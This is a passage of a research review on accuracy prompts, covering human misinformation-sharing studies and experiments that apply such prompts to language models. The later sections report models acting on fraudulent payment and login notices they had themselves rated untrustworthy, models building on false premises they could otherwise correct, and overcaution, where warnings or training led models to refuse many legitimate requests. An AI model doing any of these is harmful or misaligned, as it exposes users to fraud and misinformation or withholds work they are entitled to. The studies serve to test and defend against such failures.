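A higher drift rate is consistent with the attention account but does not prove it, because incentives can also raise the drift rate. In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, researchers gave users of a simulated platform "trust" and "distrust" buttons, so that other users' reactions rewarded true posts and penalised false ones. People became more discerning in what they shared, and the drift rate towards discerning choices rose. An accuracy prompt might likewise raise the drift rate by making people care more about accuracy for a few minutes,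 and this would be hard to distinguish from greater attention using a drift-diffusion model.

*Toward a mechanistic understanding of false news sharing* (Gollwitzer, Tump and colleagues, 2026) used the same method to compare several interventions. Warning labels shifted people's initial leaning towards better news, while media literacy tips acted later, improving how people processed the content and making them more cautious. Both substantially improved the quality of what people shared, but accuracy prompts had only subtle benefits. Labels and tips may have done more because they supply information that a bare accuracy prompt leaves out.

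### Habit and rewards

Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*, offer a different explanation for why people overlook accuracy. Likes and comments reward users for posting things that attract attention. After enough repetition, seeing a post on the platform triggers sharing without any thought about the consequences. In their experiments, with 2,476 participants in total, the 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30% to 40% of the false news shared.

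In one of these experiments, people with strong sharing habits shared 43% of true headlines and 38% of false ones, compared with 15% and 6% for people with weak habits. In signal detection terms, habitual sharers were far readier to share anything (criterion c of 0.24, compared with 1.30) and worse at separating true from false (d′ of about 0.13, compared with 0.52). They even shared headlines that challenged their own politics, which is hard to explain as partisan strategy. But the researchers measured habits and could not assign them at random, so habitual sharers may differ from others in ways that also affect what they share.

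In both the habit and attention accounts, people often share without considering accuracy, but the two accounts imply different remedies. If a reminder is enough to bring accuracy to mind, prompts should work on most people. If sharing has become automatic, a reminder will do little to change the behaviour of those who share the most misinformation, and platforms would have to change what they reward. Ceylan and colleagues found that rewarding people for accurate sharing could build better habits.

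Evidence from Twitter and Facebook fits neither the attention account nor the habit account perfectly. Pennycook and colleagues sent Twitter users a private message about accuracy, which improved the quality of their simple retweets but had no detectable effect on posts to which they had added their own words. The attention account predicts this, since people who write a comment have probably already thought about the story. The result also suggests that a reminder can interrupt at least some quick, routine sharing. But in the large Facebook trial, there was no detectable effect on people who had repeatedly shared misinformation, as the habit account would predict. These people may also believe more of what they post, but neither trial measured belief.

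### Redirecting an ability or adding one

If a prompt only redirects attention, it should help people deciding what to share and do nothing for people already judging accuracy. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested a prompt on judgements of accuracy. Inoculation means teaching people about a manipulation technique, here emotional language, before they encounter it. The researchers ran five studies with 7,286 people, using true and false headlines in versions with and without emotional manipulation.

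When people were asked to judge the accuracy of headlines, the accuracy prompt alone did not help them tell true ones from false ones. The task already required them to consider accuracy, so the reminder was redundant. If the prompt had improved their ability to recognise falsehoods, it should have helped them on this task too.

Inoculation alone also failed. It made people better at spotting emotional manipulation but not falsehoods, which makes sense because true stories can be emotional too. Combining inoculation with an accuracy prompt did improve accuracy discernment, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. This is possibly because inoculation made people suspicious of emotional language in general, and the prompt reminded them to consider whether the story was true. If so, inoculation taught people a new skill and the prompt helped them apply it properly. But the result also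 shows that a prompt can sometimes affect what people believe, as well as what they share.

Two other findings point towards redirection. Bell and Buchner's change of wording improved sharing but not judgements of accuracy. They argue that this is because sharing involves several competing goals, including social approval, whereas a question about accuracy already makes accuracy the only goal. In *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online*, tips for spotting false news helped no more than rating a single headline. The researchers concluded that the tips worked by bringing accuracy to mind and that the advice itself contributed little. Gollwitzer and colleagues' results weaken this conclusion, because their tips clearly outperformed accuracy prompts.

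It may also matter when people think about accuracy. People tend to find a headline more believable when they have seen it before. According to *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, this effect is weaker if people considered the headline's accuracy the first time they saw it. So a prompt might partly protect people's later beliefs from the effect of repetition without teaching them new facts.

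### Could participants be trying to please the researchers?

Prompted participants might share fewer false headlines because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find. The standard prompt's cover story guards against these demand effects. A general wish to look responsible would not explain the difference between the groups either, because it should affect the control group just as much.

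The survey evidence also casts doubt on demand effects as the main cause, since they should make the most transparent prompts work best. In the toolkit experiment, asking people openly about their values worked no better than the disguised headline rating, and the messages about other people's values had no detectable effect on their own. Pennycook and Rand use this last result in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* to argue against social desirability, since a message about other people's standards should trigger it more strongly than a headline rating would.

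They put more weight on another finding, which is less decisive on this point. Across 15 experiments, prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that people found least plausible (the correlation between plausibility and the prompts' effect was about 0.76 in size). This supports the idea that people draw on their own sense of what is true, but it doesn't show why they do so, because participants who wanted to please the researchers would also start by rejecting the headlines that looked most obviously false.

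Field trials largely remove the experimenter's influence. In the first Twitter experiment, the messages came from accounts with names like "CookingBot" and did not mention research, so users who changed what they shared over the next day could hardly have been trying to confirm a hypothesis. But Pennycook and colleagues realised after collecting the data that none of their planned analyses dealt properly with days on which users posted no news links. They ran 192 alternative analyses, and 82% showed a significant improvement. The later advertising trials on Facebook and Twitter, with far more users, also found effects among people who had recently shared misinformation.

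These trials show that prompts can work without a researcher to please, but demand effects may still explain part of the larger effects found in surveys. The field effects are much smaller, and nobody has measured how much of the difference comes from survey participants doing what they think the researcher wants. Social media users may also share more carefully to protect their reputation, if a message about accuracy makes them think about how a false post would look to their followers.

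### What happens when people are paid to be right?

The claim that people already have the relevant knowledge rests on their answers to direct questions about accuracy, but those answers may not be sincere. Political scientists call it partisan cheerleading when people give an answer to support their side, whether or not they believe it. For example, a Democrat might say that the economy did badly under a Republican president just because that feels like the loyal answer.

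Researchers can test for cheerleading by paying for correct answers, which gives people a reason to set loyalty aside. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, did this with factual questions that tend to divide Democrats and Republicans, and found that small payments cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. When they also offered a smaller sum for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about four fifths. Many people who had given confident partisan answers without payment evidently had no firm belief, so the unpaid answers had exaggerated the disagreement between the parties.

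Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) found in *You Cannot be Serious* that payment also reduced partisan differences in answers about the state of the economy. They concluded that many partisans treat factual questions about the economy as a chance to give an opinion unless they have a reason not to.

Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023) applied the method to news in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*. In four experiments with 3,364 Americans, paying people to be accurate made them better at judging which political headlines were true and reduced partisan bias by about 30%. People improved mostly because they became more willing to accept true headlines that suited the other party. Without payment, conservatives were less accurate than liberals, and payment closed about half of that gap. Appealing to people to be accurate, without paying them, also helped.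 But people judged accuracy less well when they were paid to identify headlines that their political allies would like.

Paid answers may not reflect what people believe, because payment rewards them for matching the researcher's answer key even if they think the key is wrong. A Republican who distrusts official unemployment figures, for example, can still report them correctly to earn a dollar. Their answer shows that they know the official figure, but not whether they accept it.

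Peterson and Iyengar (2021) tried to address this problem in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior*. They offered payment for correct answers and let people look up information before responding. Payment narrowed the partisan gap only modestly and did not change which sources people consulted. The sources people chose in the survey resembled those in their ordinary web browsing, where they had nothing to gain by cheerleading to a researcher. Peterson and Iyengar concluded that most of the disagreement was sincere. Their results fit less well with those of Bullock and colleagues. The balance between sincere belief and cheerleading probably varies with the question and with what people can find out before they answer.

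The payment studies complicate the limited-attention model because payment helped people judge headlines, a task in which they are already thinking about accuracy. That existing attention is why a prompt alone did not help people with the same kind of task in the 2024 inoculation study. How well someone separates true from false therefore depends on how much they want to be right, as well as on what they know and whether they are thinking about accuracy. Some of the people whom Pennycook and colleagues considered confused by false headlines may have been able to recognise them with a stronger reason to try.

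## What happens when accuracy-prompt experiments are run on language models?

Accuracy prompts make language models more discerning about which headlines they would share. In one experiment, the prompts had this effect on models but no detectable effect on people. It is less clear how the models tell true headlines from false ones. Models carrying out tasks for a user often act on notices they have just rated as untrustworthy. A warning reduces this, but it can also stop them from doing legitimate work.

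### Accuracy prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

Jiang and colleagues tested accuracy prompts on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 (which ran the first version of ChatGPT) and the more capable GPT-4o. They began with news headlines that psychologists had used in experiments on people. After an accuracy prompt, both models became less willing to share the false headlines and more willing to share the true ones, and GPT-4o improved more. Because the models became more willing to share true headlines, the prompt cannot merely have made them less willing to share headlines in general.

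A model might do well on these headlines because its training data included fact-checkers' verdicts on them. The second study used items from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the models again became more discerning. But the answers to TruthfulQA are online too. The third study is a better test because it used news published after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o still improved, but GPT-3.5 improved only a little.

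GPT-4o could not have memorised verdicts on those new stories, but it could have sorted them in other ways. It may have known enough about the people and places involved to find some stories implausible, which would count as using latent knowledge. It may also have reacted to how the headlines were written. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a headline's framing changed how misleading four Chinese models judged it to be.

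Jiang and colleagues write in their Chinese abstract that the prompts may shift a model's attention to truth and trigger deliberation. In their English abstract, they state more firmly that the prompts activate "deeper cognitive processes". Improvements in the model's sharing choices cannot establish either claim. Psychologists who studied the same question in people also had decision times, which suggested that prompted people did not deliberate more.

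Deliberation would also need a clearer definition for language models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o do roughly the same amount of computation for each fragment of text they write. They can work on a problem for longer only by writing out their reasoning first, so they have little room for extra deliberation when they answer a short prompt with only a rating. "Attention" is ambiguous too, because engineers use the word for the mechanism that draws on earlier parts of a model's input. To show that a prompt directs this mechanism towards truth, researchers would have to examine the model's activations, which OpenAI does not make available for these two models.

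The models may instead have imitated a person who has just been reminded to consider accuracy. Psychologists published the main papers on accuracy prompts in 2020 and 2021, early enough for both models to have learned from them how such prompts are supposed to affect people. Using recent headlines does not rule this out, because the models could still have learned about the experiment itself from those papers.

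*Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025) provides some evidence that changing a model's character can matter more than reminding it about accuracy. In the study, several models discussed possible misinformation with one another. When the researchers gave them an accuracy nudge after the first round, their final answers were more often correct. But giving each model the outlook of a "global political citizen" worked best across models.

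### The same experiment on people and their simulations

Jiang and colleagues compared their models with other researchers' results from people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran the same accuracy-prompt experiment on people and a model. They recruited 1,003 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, politics, reasoning and spending. To create what they call a digital twin of each person, they gave GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, all of that person's earlier answers and asked it to respond to the new survey as that person would.

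GPT-4.1 was instructed to allow for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". The twins' answers are therefore predictions of how a particular person would respond, and may differ from the answers the model would give as an ordinary assistant. The personal details improved these predictions only slightly. Across 164 outcomes in 19 studies, twins matched their human counterparts' answers with an average accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.734 when the model had no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers.

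The design followed the 2021 experiment by Pennycook and colleagues that included a humour condition. The researchers randomly assigned people to rate how funny an unrelated headline was, to rate unrelated headlines for accuracy, to say how important it is to share only accurate content, or to start without a prompt. Each twin was in the same condition as its human counterpart. People and twins then rated how likely they would be to share each of 16 headlines, on a scale from 1 to 6.

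The main difference from the original was that the stories were about entertainment and had no political slant. They included "Spotify Launches Playlists For Dogs Left Home Alone", which is true, and a false report of a singing spider. The table gives average willingness to share, calculated from the published regression coefficients, so the last digit may be slightly off.

| Prompt | People: false | People: true | Twins: false | Twins: true |
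|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.82 | 2.79 | 3.14 | 3.12 |
| Rate humour | 2.95 | 2.78 | 3.35 | 3.39 |
| Rate accuracy | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.79 | 3.39 |
| Importance of accuracy | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.62 | 3.04 |

Without a prompt, neither people nor twins distinguished true headlines from false ones when deciding what to share. Rating accuracy raised the twins' sharing discernment by 0.61 points, and the importance question raised it by 0.44. Neither prompt had a detectable effect on people's discernment.

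The importance question lowered people's willingness to share true and false headlines alike, by about 0.3 points. (One table in the paper prints this change as an increase, but two others correctly show a decrease.) This resembles prompt B in the earlier example, which made the reader warier but no better at telling true from false.

The human result does not rule out an effect of the usual size. In the 20 experiments pooled by Pennycook and Rand, prompts raised discernment by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.19 on this six-point scale. For rating accuracy, Peng and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.05 among people (95% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.25), and a more precise reanalysis lowered the upper limit to 0.19. People may therefore have responded a little, but the twins' gain was about three times the usual human effect.

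The twins' gains were also larger than the 2021 human results they might have been copying. Peng and colleagues repeated the original analysis, which counts any answer above the midpoint as willing to share. In that analysis, the twins' gains were 0.14 for rating accuracy and 0.12 for the importance question, compared with 0.054 and 0.038 for people.

### Why did only the simulations respond?

Peng and colleagues suggest that people enjoy entertaining stories and share them to amuse others, while a digital twin has no such enjoyment to compete with accuracy. This may help explain the human result, but it does not explain why unprompted twins shared false headlines as readily as true ones. If nothing competed with accuracy, the twins should have favoured true headlines even without a prompt.

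GPT-4.1 may have reproduced the published finding, since its training data probably included discussions of accuracy prompts and the twins, unlike the people, responded as that literature predicts. A well-known 2003 paper reported that more people agree to be organ donors when donation is the default. In another of the 19 studies, the twins showed this effect strongly, but their human counterparts showed none.

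Recall of famous results cannot fully explain the twins' answers, however. The people showed the attraction effect, a classic finding in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular, but the twins did not. The people also showed a default effect when choosing green energy, which the twins did not. The twins also do not seem to follow every hint in a survey. In a separate study of responses to instructions, they were less sensitive than people to requests to imagine scenarios or consider another point of view.

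The names of the news sources offer a simpler explanation. Every true headline appeared under the name of the BBC, PBS News, *The Economist* or *The Wall Street Journal*, and every false one under Reddit, Quora, *The National Enquirer* or *The Funny Times*. A twin that put more weight on the source after an accuracy prompt would have sorted all 16 headlines correctly without judging their content.

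Plausibility would have been a poor guide to which stories were true. The true ones included a stolen solid gold toilet and a man who asked a judge to let him fight his ex-wife with swords, while some of the false ones read like ordinary science news. In another of the 19 studies, twins considered a source's trustworthiness when choosing which article to share, and people did not. The people in the accuracy-prompt experiment knew which sources were reputable but did not use that knowledge when deciding what to share, even after a prompt. When asked at the end, they rated the reputable sources as 72% trustworthy on average and the others as 28%.

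Researchers could separate these explanations by swapping the sources. If a twin still preferred the true stories after a prompt when they appeared under *The National Enquirer*, it would have to be using the stories' content. If its preference followed the source, the prompt would have brought out knowledge about news outlets but not about the events. GPT-4.1 could also have recognised some of the true stories, which were based on real headlines. Swapping the sources wouldn't rule this out, so the researchers would also need new stories.

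The survey format may have inflated the twins' response to the accuracy prompt. The template lists all the questions and asks for the answers in one reply, so GPT-4.1 could apparently see the whole survey before answering, including later questions about how trustworthy each source was. People saw the questions in order and could not look ahead. Twins without an accuracy prompt got the same format, so it cannot explain the gain by itself, but it may have made the purpose of an accuracy prompt much easier to guess.

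### When models act on what they distrust

In both sets of experiments, a model says what it would share, but its answer has no consequences. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models on requests to act. They had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini generate false notices. They then selected 196 of these and paired each with a genuine notice from the same fictional organisation. Of the false notices, 79 concerned payments or login details and resembled familiar scams. The other 117 concerned logistics, such as a change of schedule or location.

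In the experiment, the model first reads a notice and rates its credibility from 1 to 7. In the same conversation, the user then asks it to do something in response to the notice. The model can use simulated tools to submit a form, make a payment, send a message or add a calendar event. In one example, a notice says that a bank account is locked, and the user asks the model to submit a form with their account number and a one-time code.

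The researchers counted an action as harmful if the model issued a complete command containing the details that would cause the loss. They also ran separate trials with the genuine notices to check whether the model still did legitimate work. The table gives the percentage of false notices that each of five models acted on. The last column covers only notices that the model had rated 3 or lower, a rating that Kanaan and colleagues treat as distrust.

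| Model | No rating step | With rating step | Notices rated 3 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 75% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 83% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 97% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 48% | 29% | 27% |

Most of the human studies compared separate groups, but here the same model rates a notice as untrustworthy and then acts on it. Kanaan and colleagues call this the belief-action gap, although they define credibility as a rating the model expresses and do not claim to measure an inner belief.

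Every model except Qwen3-14B was more likely to act on notices it rated higher, but the kind of notice also mattered a great deal. Gemini-3.6-Flash refused every false request about payments or login details, yet acted on 48% of the false logistics notices, which it had rated 1.70 out of 7 on average. The four other models acted on at least 93% of those logistics notices.

Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. A model cannot check whether a fictional university has moved an exam, and the user has asked it to put the change in the calendar. The scoring also treated a model that acted silently the same as one that added a warning.

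To test how much the direct request mattered, the researchers had users forward a notice with the relevant details and ask the model to handle it as it thought best. Harmful actions fell to 54% of their previous level. The models acted on 27% of the notices they distrusted, down from 67%. Actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion, so the models had become less likely to act in general. Still, much of the belief-action gap seems to come from the models doing what the user asks.

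Making the false notices less believable had a much smaller effect on harmful actions. When the researchers added spelling mistakes and urgent capital letters, the average credibility rating fell by 0.96 points, but the rate of harmful actions fell by only 4.8 percentage points.

### Rating a notice changes what a model does with it

The rating step is itself a cue to consider truth, like having people rate every headline before deciding whether to share it. When Kanaan and colleagues removed the step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. The rise was 27 points for notices about payments and login details and 7 points for those about logistics.

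A fall in harmful actions could mean that rating makes a model less likely to act on any request. The researchers tested this on two of the models with 204 real attacks, taken from fact-checkers' archives and a collection of fraudulent text messages, and 203 genuine requests. The rating step reduced the share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B acted on from 92.2% to 77.5%, and the share that Gemma-2-9B acted on from 93.6% to 86.8%. Both models carried out 97.5% of the genuine requests with or without the rating step.

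If acting on a genuine request counts as a hit and acting on an attack counts as a false alarm, these rates give a d′ of 0.54 without the rating step and 1.20 with it for Llama, and 0.44 and 0.84 for Gemma. Rating a message therefore seems to make the models better at distinguishing attacks from genuine requests when they act. As with the human prompts, the question adds no information, so the improvement must come from what is already in the models or the message. The evidence is limited to two small models, each tested once, and both carried out nearly all the genuine requests, so a small drop in that share would be hard to detect.

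Better discrimination does not show why the models changed their behaviour. They may have been staying consistent with their own ratings. Once a model has written "2" beside a notice, that rating is part of the text it is continuing, and refusing fits it better than acting. The reminder condition suggests that the earlier rating matters, since harmful actions fell by a further 16 points on average when the researchers repeated a model's own rating back to it before the request. For Gemma-2-9B, they fell from 83% to 56%. The main results do not give rates for genuine requests after the reminder, so harmful actions may have fallen partly because the models became less willing to act on any request.

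### A warning makes models more cautious

Kanaan and colleagues also tested a forewarning, placed before the notice and the rating question. It described urgent deadlines, account verification and fee payments as commonly used for fraud, and included the instruction "Verify any such claim through an independent official channel before acting." This is more than an accuracy prompt, since it describes what false notices look like and how to respond to them.

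Compared with an unrelated message, the forewarning reduced harmful actions by 8 to 21 points in four of the five models and hardly changed them in Qwen3-14B. Longer messages that added examples of false notices worked no better. The next table shows each model's behaviour with the rating step alone and with the forewarning added. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the percentages Kanaan and colleagues published.

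| Model | Harmful actions | Genuine actions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% | 1.08 → 0.70 | −1.21 → −0.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% | 1.37 → 1.07 | −1.64 → −1.34 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% | 1.74 → 1.35 | −1.45 → −0.73 |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% | 1.78 → 1.43 | −0.34 → 0.76 |

Qwen3-14B is missing because it carried out every genuine request, and d′ has no finite value for a rate of 100%.

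The forewarning made Gemini-3.6-Flash much more cautious, with no sign that it chose its actions better. The model nearly stopped taking harmful actions, but it also stopped doing almost half of the legitimate work it had done before. Its criterion rose by 1.10, from a slight readiness to act to a marked reluctance, which is far too large a change for chance to explain. Its d′ fell by 0.35, but chance could explain that fall, which is about 1.6 standard errors in a rough calculation that treats the notices as independent.

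The results for the other models are less clear because they depend on the measure. For Gemma-2-27B, the gap between genuine and harmful actions widened from 27 to 40 percentage points, which looks like better discernment, but d′ fell. When a model carries out nearly every request, a stricter criterion removes more harmful actions than genuine ones even if discrimination stays the same. But a d′ based on a rate of 99% is fragile, because it depends on about two failures in 196 trials. In an earlier study with only twenty notices, a forewarning cut the same model's harmful actions from 77% to 44% and its genuine actions from 98% to 91%, so d′ rose slightly, from 1.3 to 1.5.

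The forewarning and the two longer messages improved the models' credibility ratings, raising the AUC for telling genuine notices from false ones in all five models by between 0.02 and 0.20. But a model could rank notices more accurately after a warning without acting more selectively. Qwen3-14B still acted on 97% of the false notices, and Gemini turned down many genuine requests. Part of Gemini's caution may be explained by the warning's instruction to verify claims before acting, since none of the simulated tools allowed it to check anything.

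Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, provide further evidence that a model's readiness to act can change separately from its ability to tell when it should act. On a test of when to use a tool, Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and Phi used it on most examples, including many where it should not have. The researchers then retrained four models to be more ready to act, and found no significant change in their ability to tell when they should.

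Even irrelevant text can change a model's criterion. In a separate test where models only rated credibility, Kanaan and colleagues found that an unrelated message raised Llama-3.1-8B's criterion by 0.28, twice as much as a short warning did. The unrelated message barely changed AUC (0.671, compared with 0.672 without it), while the warning raised it to 0.713. Researchers who measured only average credibility, with no unrelated message for comparison, could easily mistake a general shift towards scepticism for an effect of the warning. The AUC values in that test are also weak evidence of how well the model separates true from false claims, because an audit of 150 of the supposedly misleading items found none that was verifiably false.

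### Training models to refuse false notices

Kanaan and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which, unlike prompting, adjusts a model's internal settings by training it on further examples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to refuse 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones, then tested them on the 204 real attacks. With the rating step, training reduced Llama's harmful actions from 77.5% to 27.3% and Gemma's from 86.8% to 15.5%. Llama still carried out 96.6% of genuine requests, but Gemma carried out only 83.9%.

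These changes are much larger than those from any prompt on the same models, and discrimination clearly improved. With the rating step, d′ rose from 1.20 to 2.43 for Llama and from 0.84 to 2.01 for Gemma. But training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognise false notices, so the gain does not show that the models could do so before training.

The trained models still depended on the rating step, even though their training examples contained no rating questions. Without it, Llama acted on 70.9% of the attacks and Gemma on 43.8%, and Llama's results varied widely between training runs. Gemma also carried out more genuine requests without the step (99.0%, compared with 83.9% with it), and its d′ was slightly higher, at 2.48. Rating a notice had improved discrimination in the untrained models, but it mainly made the trained Gemma more reluctant to act.

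Training can also do harm. For comparison, the researchers trained the same two models only on genuine requests, and both then acted on at least 97% of the real attacks. Practice at carrying out legitimate requests had made them more likely to carry out any request.

### Do newer models respond differently?

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the standard accuracy-prompt experiment on the strongest models of 2026. Jiang and colleagues found larger gains in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5, so prompts might become more useful as models improve. The larger gains could come from GPT-4o's greater knowledge or from its better instruction-following.

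Peng and colleagues also built twins on newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Across all 19 studies, none matched people's answers significantly better than GPT-4.1. This comparison used overall scores, which do not show whether the newer twins would also have overreacted to an accuracy prompt.

Gemini-3.6-Flash, the newest model that Kanaan and colleagues tested, committed the fewest harmful actions in every condition. It acted on only 5% of the fraudulent text messages, while each of the other models acted on at least 79%. Forewarning also reduced its legitimate work more than that of any other model. Results from a single model cannot show whether other recent models would react the same way.

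## Does telling a model to be accurate make its answers truer?

Telling a model to be accurate often makes its answers truer, but mainly when its task is something other than giving true answers. Models that correct a false claim when asked about it directly will often build on the same claim while drafting a report or planning a lesson, and a reminder to be accurate can lead them to correct some of these claims. Reminders help less with plain factual questions, where the task is already to give a true answer, and they cannot supply knowledge that a model lacks. Many of the experiments test models only on false claims, so they cannot show whether reminders help models distinguish true claims from false ones or just make them more likely to reject any claim.

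### General instructions to be truthful

An early test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. They tried several prompts on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. In the "helpful" prompt, they told GPT-3 to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With this prompt, 58% of its answers were true, the best result for any model they tested. A human participant scored 94%. A "harmful" prompt, written to encourage false answers, made GPT-3 less truthful.

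TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a true answer because it asserts nothing false. With the helpful prompt, 21% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, 37% were true but gave little or no information, and 42% were false. Much of GPT-3's apparent truthfulness therefore came from declining to answer, which requires a stricter criterion for making claims but no better ability to distinguish true claims from false ones.

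OpenAI had not yet trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, so the model continued whatever text it received. A passage that opens with a warning against myths is likely to continue with careful answers. The helpful prompt may therefore have worked by changing the kind of writer GPT-3 imitated.

Chatbot users often try something similar by giving the model a persona, with an opening line like "You are an expert physician". In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng and colleagues tested 162 personas on models from four families, using 2,410 factual questions. On average, the models were no more accurate with a persona than without one.

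A cue to be accurate may be redundant when the question already asks for a correct answer, as with people who were already judging headlines for accuracy. Assigning the model a persona doesn't give it new facts either. If a model gets such a question wrong, the cause is more likely to be missing knowledge or faulty recall than a failure to prioritize accuracy.

### False claims inside ordinary tasks

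Models have more room to improve when a user's request takes a false claim for granted. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, wrote 300 false claims with the help of a language model and presented each one both alone and as part of a task. The task gave some background about the user, described the output they wanted and discouraged unrequested comments. For example, a graduate student working on a thesis might ask for a paragraph about an event that never happened.

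The eight models corrected between 80% and 99% of the claims they saw alone, but far fewer when the claims were inside tasks. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 96.3% to 10.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 99.0% to 68.3%. Qwen3.5-Plus's rate fell least, from 98.7% to 79.7%.

These figures overstate how often a model would go along with a false claim in a single request. The researchers tried up to ten tasks per claim and appear to have counted a failure if the model complied in any of them. The user had also discouraged extra comments, so the models were partly following instructions. Even so, the comparison shows that a model can have the relevant knowledge and leave it out of its answer.

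Chen, Lin and colleagues then tested an explicit instruction to check facts on 134 claims that Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, had corrected when they were presented alone but not inside a task. The instruction raised its correction rate from 0% to 20.5%. It did not help Llama-3.1-8B, which corrected 39.6% of the same claims inside tasks without the instruction and 38.1% with it.

Part of Qwen's gain may have little to do with the meaning of the instruction. In a separate test, the researchers added a random set of numbers to the model's activations, and its correction rate rose from 0% to 10%. Some of its failures were evidently so close to being successes that almost any disturbance could reverse them.

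The experiment also had no requests built on true claims. An instruction to check facts could make a model dispute true claims as well as false ones, and the correction rate would not show this. Qwen scored about the same on a general test of knowledge and reasoning with the instruction (78.9%) as without it (77.6%). That makes a broad loss of ability unlikely, but it does not show whether the model had become too ready to object.

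Teachers can run into the same problem. A neuromyth is a common but false belief about the brain and learning, such as the idea that pupils learn better when lessons match their "visual" or "auditory" style. In a study summarised by Loughborough University, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek recognised neuromyths in true-or-false questions but missed them in practical requests. When a user asked for help with "visual learners", ChatGPT often suggested activities for them without questioning the premise.

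When the researchers told the models to correct unsupported assumptions, the answers became "more accurate and more cautious". The models also explained why the assumption in the question might be misleading. Such an explanation is better evidence of knowledge than a refusal, because greater caution alone wouldn't be expected to produce the right explanation. However, the instruction hinted that the question might contain a mistake. Ruling out general suspicion would require running the same test on teachers' requests with sound assumptions.

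### Permission to refuse

A model can't carry out some requests without saying something false. "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol" is one example, because Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) sent five models requests of this kind about 50 pairs of drug names. They had earlier shown that the models could match the names almost perfectly. Yet GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama-3-8B complied with 47. Llama-3-70B did best, but rejected only 21.

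The researchers tried two additions to the prompt. One told the model it could reject the request, and the other asked it to recall the relevant facts about the drugs first. Permission alone led GPT-4 to reject 32 of the 50 requests and GPT-4o to reject 31, but it made little difference to the two Llama models. With both additions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each rejected 47 and correctly explained that the two names referred to the same drug. Llama-3-70B rejected 46, and GPT-4o-mini rejected 31.

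Since permission to refuse gives the GPT models no information about drugs, they must already have been able to spot the problem. Without permission, they may have treated the request as an order. The recall hint gives more help because it points to the fact that exposes the error. Chen, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such hints would be hard to provide in general, since the prompt writer has to know in advance which fact the model will need.

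Llama-3-8B, by contrast, rejected 33 requests without giving the correct reason when both additions were used, up from one. The missing explanations suggest that much of the change was caution, or that the model could not connect the names while also dealing with the request. A study that counted only refusals would have recorded a large improvement.

The researchers did not test these prompts on valid requests, so the false-alarm rate is unknown even for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They did test valid requests after training GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B on 300 examples of illogical requests and suitable refusals. The trained models rejected 100% and 99%, respectively, of illogical requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, but carried out only 15 and 12 of 20 valid requests. Chen, Gao and colleagues consider this a reasonable balance because the models always explained their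 refusals, though users might be less satisfied with a model that refuses a quarter or more of their valid requests.

A model may also have no fact to recall because the user mentioned something that does not exist. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, inserted one fabricated detail into each of 300 medical queries. According to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*, these details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Six models repeated or elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases.

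Mahmud Omar told HealthDay that a one-line warning cut these errors "dramatically". The average error rate across models fell considerably, from 66%, but was still 44% with the warning. GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23%. The measure covers only fabricated details. A doctor would also want to know whether the warning made models doubt rare but real conditions, since those can have unfamiliar names too.

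### Warnings about false documents

Chatbots often answer questions using a document that the user supplies or a search engine finds. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the document is wrong. They first asked each model multiple-choice questions without a document and kept the questions it answered correctly. They then added a paragraph arguing for one of the wrong options and counted how often the model switched to that option.

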